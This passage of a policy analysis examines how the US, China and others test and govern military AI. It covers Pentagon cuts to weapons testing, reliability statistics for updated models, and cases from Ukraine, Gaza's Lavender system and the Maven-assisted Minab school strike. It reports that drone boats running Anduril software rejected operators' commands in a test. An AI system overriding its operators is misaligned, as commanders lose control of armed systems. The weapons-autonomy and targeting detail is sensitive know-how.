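China's list is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. On that reading, a drone that selects and kills people without supervision would not count as unacceptable if it could be recalled, or if it could tell a soldier from a farmer. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, so China can renounce such weapons without weakening its military. The list suggests that China regards an unstoppable weapon as a bad one, but it gives little indication of how much testing China would accept to avoid building one.

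| | United States | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | Safe, secure and robust within well-defined uses | States should keep improving safety, reliability and controllability |
| Testing | Realistic trials, retesting after changes, senior review of some weapons | Testing throughout service life, by NATO or national procedures | Better safety assessment, with no procedure in the position paper |
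| Deactivation | Operators can switch functions off, and a weapon that can't stay within its limits breaks off or asks for input | Users can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | People can suspend or stop a weapon at any time |
| Who holds control | Commanders and operators, using "appropriate" judgment | People, with clear responsibility and suitable human–machine interaction | "Human control", in an army that answers to the Communist Party |

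China's wording on deactivation is the strictest of the three. Taken literally, it would rule out any drone that fights beyond radio contact, because nobody could suspend it. The American directive allows for this case by letting the weapon break off an attack on its own. American wording is stricter than China's on testing, because it specifies who must check what, while China's position paper contains only aims. But China's Central Military Commission issued new rules in 2022 for testing military equipment in general, including operational trials and assessment in service, so the vagueness of China's diplomatic papers doesn't mean that its army skips tests.

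### Who gives the orders

The People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, is the armed wing of the Communist Party. Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and political commissars share authority with military commanders in its units. In the United States, orders run from an elected president through the secretary of defense to commanders in the field. The White House defines the chain of command in NSPM-11 as a succession of individuals who direct and control forces "to accomplish a lawful objective".

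Both governments therefore want AI that obeys orders, but such AI protects other people only as far as its orders do. Party control could either raise or lower China's demand for reliability. Leaders who worry about loyalty have good reason to distrust a machine whose decisions they can't inspect, but they might also prefer software to an officer who could refuse an order. Washington also worries about control, because a company might switch off or alter a model in use. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the clause against this as one of the more important parts of NSPM-11.

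### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese specialists seem to see unreliable AI as a military weakness. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by officers, defence-industry researchers and academics. The writers complained about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and vulnerability to attack, and many doubted that the systems were trustworthy enough for war. They mainly described these faults as obstacles to fighting well.

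The articles are better evidence of a shared demand than the diplomatic papers because they were written for a domestic audience. They are still limited evidence, since researchers have a reason to stress problems they want funding to solve, and publishing an article doesn't delay a weapon. An army could also believe that both unreliable AI and slow approval lose battles, so concern about its own faults doesn't rule out taking advantage of a rival's caution, which Ruzic thinks Wang Ronghui recommends in the *PLA Daily*.

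### Declarations and talks

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and to keep the means to disengage or deactivate it, much as the Pentagon's own principles require. More than 50 states, many of them American allies, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. It mostly shows agreement among states that would have cooperated anyway.

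When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they reached a narrower agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by promising this, since neither wanted to hand that decision to software, and neither side can verify that the other is keeping the promise. But a mistaken launch by either country would be a disaster for both, so each has an interest in the other keeping control of its nuclear weapons, an interest it doesn't have in the case of drones.

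The United States has since withdrawn one of the rules supporting this commitment. Guidance accompanying Biden's 2024 memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from critical steps in nuclear decisions, but NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance". The principle remains in law because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 made human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions part of US policy.

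Agreement has become rarer at the REAIM summits, a series of government meetings on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed a modest call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and that neither the United States nor China did. The declaration supported human responsibility, clear lines of command, testing and training, all of which Directive 3000.09 already requires of American weapons. The US refusal therefore looks more like reluctance to make promises to other states about testing than opposition to testing itself.

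In Geneva, a group of government experts has discussed firmer rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN called for a binding agreement by 2026. In July 2026 Just Security judged that the talks had not met their main goals, largely because states disagree about what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November.

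The group decides by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block a text. A ban limited to weapons with all five of China's characteristics would restrict each of them very little. A ban on every weapon its crew can't recall would restrict them much more, because it would cover drones built to keep attacking after the enemy has jammed their radio link.

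## What weapons buyers and testers do in practice

Rules that require realistic tests have little effect without people to run the tests and time to finish them. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon made cuts to the office that checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, gave a new board the power to waive testing rules, and ordered that new commercial AI models reach users within a month of release. It was responding to real delays, since its most expensive weapons programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable capability.

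### From requirement to fielding

An armed service first writes down what a weapon must do. A programme office hires a contractor to design it, and both run developmental tests to find faults in the design. The contractor then builds a small first batch, and the service's test organisation runs operational tests, which try those weapons in realistic conditions, usually before the service commits to full production.

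The service that wants a weapon also tests it, so more than 40 years ago Congress created an outside check, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E judges whether the services' tests are good enough, and by law every major programme needs DOT&E's approval for its operational test plan.

In January 2020 the Pentagon revised its acquisition rules to let the services choose among several routes, some much faster. For weapons, the most important fast route is the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets a service build a prototype or field a nearly finished system within about five years and skip some of the usual steps. Software and urgent combat needs have their own routes.

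DOT&E's formal mandate does not cover the middle tier. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational tests. It is hard to prove that a service chose it for that reason, because a service that only wanted its weapon sooner would make the same choice.

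### The cuts at the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop every function the law did not require and to reduce its staff. He justified the order by saying that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the deployment of the best systems (Defense News, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). The table uses figures from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit of the reorganisation.

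| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Defense News gives the starting figure as 126 posts, so the cut was either 66 or 76 percent, depending on which count is right. The office has since recovered part of the loss. One of the two units it abolished had handled emerging technologies, along with policy and strategic initiatives.

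The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. According to GAO, programmes left the list for reasons including finished tests, cancellations, mergers and DOT&E's decisions that they no longer needed oversight. A cancelled weapon needs no tests, so the drop of 92 programmes overstates the loss of scrutiny. But the staff shrank by at least 66 percent, more than the list's 35 percent. Using the lower count of posts, there were about three programmes per post before the order, nearly six just after it, and about four by January 2026.

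The staff who follow individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They named electronic warfare as a gap in expertise, which matters because jamming seems to have made the Excalibur shell ineffective in Ukraine. GAO did not report any case in which a faulty weapon had already reached troops undetected, but a year may be too short for one to appear.

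Rank mattered as well as staff numbers, because a junior official finds it harder to stop a general's programme. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that these officials had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

The Pentagon expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year. Ten years of savings at that rate would equal about an eighth of one percent of the $2.4 trillion it plans to spend on its most expensive weapons, so the case for the cuts depends on whether they get weapons into the field faster.

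### The Barrier Removal Board and the 30-day rule

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law, including testing requirements. The board cannot waive DOT&E's approval of test plans for major programmes, because a statute requires that approval. But as worded, the power could extend to the tests in Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than law. The public text of the strategy sets no conditions for granting a waiver.

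The same under secretary oversees policy for developmental testing and, under the directive, the minimum reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons. Since August 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has also reported to this official. So one person is responsible for setting the standards, waiving them and getting AI into use quickly. The navy's submarine safety programme deliberately gives those jobs to separate offices.

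Hegseth also ordered the AI office to arrange with vendors for the force to have access to the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. His other primary criterion is "model objectivity", meaning truthful answers without ideological tuning. Truthfulness is part of reliability for an office assistant, but neither criterion covers whether a model keeps working when conditions change or stops when its user tells it to. *Governance as a “Blocker”* also criticizes the term "objectivity" as undefined.

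War on the Rocks notes that Hegseth left how to meet the deadline to later guidance. Congress has meanwhile taken a different approach. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a security framework, assessment teams for AI models and protected environments for testing them. The board can't waive these requirements because they are set by law.

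When Hegseth presented his wider procurement reform in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade makes sense if the acquisition risk is wasted money and the operational risk is soldiers with no weapon. But if a weapon's faults first appear in combat, as the Mark 14's did, accepting more acquisition risk also increases operational risk.

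### What happened to the responsible AI programme

The Pentagon's policy treats safety as a way to speed up the adoption of AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the department set up its Responsible AI programme on the theory that trustworthy systems would overcome soldiers' hesitation to use them. Its 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort, such as building test tools and training staff.

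The department has given the programme fewer staff than one would expect if it believed the theory. Oliverio reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its staff were busy with a toolkit for generative AI.

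GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and software agents.

- Four respondents said that no requirement for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Four had not identified the project's operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's output once it was in use.

All ten projects GAO reviewed had taken at least one step towards oversight, and seven expected continuous monitoring. The ten make up less than 3 percent of the 378 projects the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Still, NPR reported that officials acknowledged to GAO that projects don't always follow the guidelines closely, which is more telling than an outside critic's complaint.

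Most of this predates Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy cannot explain it. GAO ran its survey in the summer of 2025, months before the strategy came out, and the council had stopped meeting before Hegseth took office. In November 2024, the DoD Inspector General found that the AI office was still developing a plan to carry out its 2023 adoption strategy. The work more likely went unfinished because, under both administrations, nobody's budget or promotion depended on finishing it.

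The Pentagon also does not reliably learn from what it buys. In April 2026, GAO reported that no Pentagon policy required officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which tests to write into a contract. Vendors may fill that gap. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns that industry leaders increasingly help shape the testing and oversight of products they profit from.

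### Slow and poorly tested at once

The Pentagon tests too little and is still slow, which suggests that testing is not the main cause of delay. In 2019, shortly before the department rewrote its rules to emphasise speed, the expected time for its major programmes to deliver a first capability averaged 10 years. By June 2025 the average was about 12 years, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that it had risen again. Several programmes had postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates, which probably leaves less time for tests at the end. The V-22 programme cut its tests under similar time pressure.

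Of 40 programmes that entered the faster route, known as the middle tier, between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with technology that was not ready. Some of the programmes GAO reviewed were ending without producing anything a unit could use. GAO said programmes should finish developing immature technology before they enter the faster route, or develop it separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) argues that the delays programme managers often blame on problems found in testing began much earlier, when officials promised too much to get a programme approved. The tests reveal these delays, and cancelling a test would leave the fault in the weapon. GAO recommends involving testers while a programme is still planning what to buy, testing in repeated cycles, getting regular user feedback, and using digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched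 to the real weapon.

Suppose a design takes 36 months and each round of tests takes one month. A fault takes two months to correct if testers find it early, and eight if they find it after the design is finished and other parts depend on it. A weapon with four faults then takes 69 months with a single round of tests at the end, but 50 months with six rounds during the design that catch all four early. Repeated testing is slower only if the design has no faults, in which case it takes 42 months instead of 37. For a new weapon, a force may therefore not have to choose between speed and reliability, provided that the early tests are realistic enough to find the faults.

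GAO bases its advice on the practices of leading companies, whose products don't have to work against an enemy. The proximity fuze is a military example of the same method. GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent needs, but few in its rules for major and middle-tier acquisitions, which account for most of the spending.

The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to GAO's slides, the one it rejected called for the Navy to include agreements for regular user feedback in its test plans. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels* reports a similar complaint that the Navy does not involve the fleet when it plans operational tests of new ships. The Navy has good reason to listen to its crews, since it was slow to act on their reports of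 defects in the Mark 14 torpedo.

Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapons purchases, said in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) that these problems had lasted through numerous administrations over 35 years.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

The usual sequence of tests assumes that a weapon's design eventually stops changing. A missile enters full production years after its first prototype, and test results can influence the decision to begin that production. AI has no such decision point unless commanders create one, because software costs almost nothing to copy and an update can reach every unit on the same day.

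Frequent updates are hard to test because it takes many trials to show that a system is reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 tasks, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. At ten drone flights a day, that takes 30 days, the most Hegseth's rule would allow. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, they need about 3,000 flights, or 300 days. If the developer retrains the model every month, testers can't simply add this month's flights to last month's, because last month's flights tested a different model.

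A better average can also hide new faults. Suppose the old model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one labels 960. The new model might have corrected 30 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. A crew that had learned to be careful around tractors must now learn what the new mistakes are. If they all involve ambulances, the update has made the drone more dangerous even though its accuracy has improved.

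The 30-day rule could make full tests pointless as well as difficult. If a vendor releases a model every 60 days and a thorough test takes 90, troops start using each model on day 30 and switch to its successor on day 90, when the test results arrive. A force that waited for the results would always use an older model. Waiting may be acceptable for choosing targets, where a familiar fault is easier to manage than an unknown one, but it would be a poor choice for defending a network against attackers who already have the newer model.

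Testers often can't inspect the models they test, either. An Air Force respondent told GAO that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). If testers don't know what a model was trained on, they can't rule out that the training data included their test questions. The Marine Corps lacked even the department's Responsible AI tools on its classified systems.

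Repeated testing, which GAO recommends, suits AI better than a single large trial. A force could run the same automated tests on every update, compare individual mistakes as well as averages, and give the new model to a few units while the rest keep the old one. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Finding out what an enemy could do to the model still requires people to attack it, and DOT&E has lost the staff needed to arrange that.

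### China and Europe

Almost all the public evidence on how buyers behave is American, because Congress pays auditors to look for failures and publish them. There seem to be no public audits of how often Chinese units skip the trials their rules require, and the Pentagon's unfinished responsible AI plan is a reason not to assume that militaries follow such rules. Sound public evidence on how European armies test AI weapons is also scarce. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the United States tests its military AI more or less carefully than its rivals.

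## Rapid fielding in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armies that field AI before it is ready hope to find and fix its faults in use. Recent wars suggest that they fix some kinds of fault much sooner than others. Ukrainian drone crews complain directly to the manufacturers, who often change the drone within weeks. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army found that a system for identifying militants misidentified one person in ten, and went on using it. American forces opened their 2026 campaign against Iran with a target database, parts of which were years out of date, and on the first day they hit a primary school.

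### From complaint to altered drone in Ukraine

Most Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies through video goggles. They cost around $500 each. The pilot usually sees when one fails, because the picture breaks up or the drone stops responding, and a second drone often films the target from above. The crew then messages the manufacturer, sometimes the same day. If Russia has jammed the frequency, a workshop near the front can swap the radio, and the manufacturer builds the next batch with a different one. New software can take days, and new hardware usually takes weeks. The process repeats when Russia finds the new frequency.

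Ukraine also rewards manufacturers whose drones work. Units upload video of their hits, and officials award points for each hit they can confirm. The units spend the points on drones of their choice in an online market, so a manufacturer that ignores complaints loses customers.

Even so, most Ukrainian FPV drones never reach their targets. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimated the failure rate at 60 to 80 percent, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. They also credited drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Three years of rapid correction kept the drones useful against an enemy that was also adapting, but did not make them reliable.

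Ukraine can tolerate most of its drones failing to reach their targets because the drones are cheap. Doubling the share that arrive, from 30 to 60 percent, would save money only if it added less than $500 to the price of each drone, not counting the crew's time and the danger they face on each flight. So a force may sensibly leave a fault in place even when it wastes the force's own weapons.

Ukrainian manufacturers are more careful about letting software choose the target. Matviyuk, of the drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. According to the article, the risk of hitting the wrong thing is a reason Aero Center and other Ukrainian companies are cautious. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) likewise found that drones still need a lot of help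 from their pilots. Ukraine is fighting mostly on its own territory, and the civilians near a target are often its own citizens. That gives its army a reason to avoid mistakes that is much weaker for an army fighting abroad.

### American drones that crews stopped using

In February 2022, after trials against competitors, the US Army chose a version of the X2, made by the Californian company Skydio, as its short-range reconnaissance drone. Skydio then sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine, where Russian jamming cut their links. The Wall Street Journal's *How American Drones Failed to Turn the Tide in Ukraine* (2024) reported that Ukrainians found American drones in general expensive, prone to faults and hard to repair. Many Ukrainian units bought cheaper Chinese drones instead.

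Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, accepted that the drone had not succeeded at the front. Skydio used Ukrainian feedback to design the X10, whose radio can change frequency when jammed. It announced the X10 in September 2023, about a year and a half after the invasion. Ukrainian workshops had changed radios many times by then. Designing a whole new aircraft takes longer than changing a radio, but Skydio was also far from its users and sold mainly to customers who did not face jamming.

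The American company Anduril had similar trouble with its Altius attack drones. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the drones had crashed or missed their targets in Ukraine, and that soldiers there stopped using them in 2024. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. This justifies failures on a test range, where engineers are looking for them, but a crew that launches an Altius at a Russian vehicle and misses also gives away its position.

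In both cases the Ukrainian force corrected its problem quickly by changing suppliers, regardless of what the manufacturer did. An army can do this with small drones because dozens of companies sell them, but it can't easily replace a targeting system that its whole headquarters uses.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel used two AI systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war and that analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) in *+972 Magazine*, which was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

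The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The army then approved the system for wide use. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no such link.

That figure depends on where the army set the threshold score. Lowering the threshold adds less certain cases, so an error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at a lower one. The officers said the threshold kept changing. One of them said developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The system could therefore mark police and civil defence workers whose phone habits resembled a fighter's.

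One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. Checking 37,000 names at that rate would take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working 60-hour weeks could finish in about two weeks. Trained analysts were scarce and the army wanted targets immediately, but a longer check still seems to have been feasible.

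The Israeli military denies much of this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it had approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check either version, because the officers spoke anonymously and neither the sample nor the review times are public. The military's description is compatible with part of the officers' account, since a database that compares sources can still produce a ranking. The main dispute is over how much checking came afterwards.

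According to the officers, to save time the army also stopped checking who had died in strikes on the low-ranking suspects Lavender had marked. If so, it gave up its main way of learning whether the 90 percent figure still held.

### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports in one program. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes rather than hours or days (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The system can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz called it a dashboard for commanders.

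The campaign began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kane and Chaudhry, that was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 13,000 strikes over 38 days averaged about 340 a day. Steckler agrees that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but says this did not bring strategic success.

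If software lets a headquarters carry out ten times as many strikes, the share that go wrong must fall by 90 percent to keep the number of wrong strikes the same. There is little public evidence that this share fell. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. Those figures are old for this technology, and the software used in 2026 may have been much better. The figures also measure only how well Maven recognises objects in images.

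In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians, which rose. The software may not have caused the rise, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017. But the rise counts against assuming that AI makes strikes more precise.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor later lowered the figure to 156.

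The firmest published findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which concluded that two cruise missiles from a US strike hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The head of Central Command has testified that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base. The Pentagon carried out its own investigation but had not published it by late October, so all information about AI's role comes from officials and other sources speaking to journalists.

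Their accounts trace the error to the school's site, which had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a single site in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance for the school three years later. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The database therefore still listed the school as a military site.

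The sources disagree about the software's role. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts. They say the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades, and that the Pentagon mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They also think AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

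Both accounts could be true if analysts failed to update a record, Maven used the outdated record, and staff accepted the resulting recommendation. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked into whether AI was to blame, and that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play the decisive part. The early suspicion that Claude had picked the school therefore has no good public support. It is more plausible that the speed of the process gave people less chance to catch an existing error, but no published inquiry has established this.

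The most damaging allegation, made to CNN by three sources, is that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted users to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag the age of their data, and that failing to set them up properly would be a preventable mistake. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts worked but people overrode them, so a more reliable program would not have saved the school unless its users also had time to act on its warnings.

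A check would not have taken long. At an hour per target, 125 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The school was a fixed site, so analysts could have checked it at any time before the war. Albergotti says that reviewers normally look over targets again in the last day or two before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images, but nobody has said publicly whether they did so here. The usual argument for speed, that soldiers will die while engineers test, is hard to apply to a list that the military had been keeping for years.

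Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions shaped by AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves a target based on an incorrect record has no more control over the outcome than the crews who fired on friendly aircraft because of misleading screens.

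### Haste without a war

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within 24 months to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected the program to force early decisions about which AI was mature and trustworthy enough to deploy. By the August 2025 deadline, hundreds of the vehicles had been delivered, according to press reports.

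Drone boats of the kind the programme was buying had serious trouble in tests off California. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled and another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed these accidents to software failures and human error, and said the Pentagon had paused a contract with one of the software suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported that in another test, in May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected their operators' commands and went idle as a precaution. Anduril said, as it had about Ukraine, that such failures are part of development.

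Going idle is a safe way to fail in an exercise, but in battle it would leave a dozen boats floating in front of the enemy. Still, the tests let the Navy find the faults before a war, under its own supervision and without enemy fire. Replicator's problem was its schedule, which allowed for few faults. A boat that eventually passed these tests might still fail under Russian or Chinese jamming.

### Who suffers from an error, and who sees it

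These cases broadly support the idea that a force corrects the faults that hurt it and is slower with those that hurt other people.

| Fault | Who suffers most | Can the user see it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed FPV drones | Ukrainian crews | Yes, on video | New radios within weeks, though most drones still fail |
| Jammed Skydio drones | Ukrainian crews | Yes | Crews used other drones, and Skydio designed a new one |
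| Wrong names from Lavender | People in Gaza | Seldom | By the officers' account, the army kept using it |
| Old records in the US target database | Civilians at the site | Seldom | Little until after Minab |
| Drone boats that failed in tests | The US Navy | Yes | The Pentagon paused a software contract |

The third column explains the results about as well as the second. Suppose a fault misdirects one strike in 200, and the force traces a share v of those misdirected strikes back to the cause. It then finds the fault after 200/v strikes on average. A drone crew that sees every failure has v close to 1, so it finds the fault after about 200 flights. A headquarters that traces only one misdirected strike in 50 finds it after an average of 10,000 strikes, more than three-quarters of the number in the Iran campaign. By then, about 50 strikes will have hit the wrong place.

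Old records in the American target database waste the military's own missiles as well as killing civilians, so the military has long had its own reason to fix them. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that the GAO pointed out weaknesses in the system in 2020. But hardly anyone could see the waste, because a missile that destroys an empty warehouse looks like a success on video when the building on the list is gone.

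A military can spot harm to civilians more easily if it employs people to look for it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began a programme to do this in 2022, mapping where civilians were and studying the risks more closely before an attack, and ended it in 2025. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that such specialists never assessed the school, and linked this partly to the cuts. Nobody can be sure that they would have caught the error, but their job was to look for things like a school inside a supposed base.

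The response to Minab is the best evidence against the pattern. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information and tightened its reviews before strikes. The changes came within seven months, much faster than the US Navy fixed its torpedoes, even though the dead were foreign civilians.

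That response came only after an extreme case. Most of the victims were children. Reporters and UN investigators reconstructed the attack, and members of Congress demanded the findings. Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of a school. A strike that kills one family in a house on an old list attracts much less attention, and its cause may never become public. The new Maven still can't correct the official database by itself, so analysts must update the old records by hand.

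## How jamming and speed push weapons toward autonomy

When an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone usually fails. Manufacturers can let software steer the final approach instead, which makes the drone hit its target more often, but nobody can call it back once the link is lost. Under jamming, an army may therefore have to give up some control to get reliability, whereas people who expect military demand to produce safe AI tend to assume that the two come together.

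### Where human choice ends

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off its drones, and hills or buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

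VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, deals with jamming in two ways. If the signal weakens on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software flies the rest of the attack. A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target through the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

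| Stage | What a person chooses | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The target, and every movement until impact | The drone usually crashes or misses |
| Cruise mode | The course, and the target if the link returns | The drone flies straight on |
| Image lock | The target and the moment of lock-on | The attack continues and nobody can stop it |
| Software proposes a target | Whether to accept it | After acceptance, the same as image lock |
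| Onboard search and selection | The launch, and any limits on area, time and target type | The drone carries on, since it needs no link |

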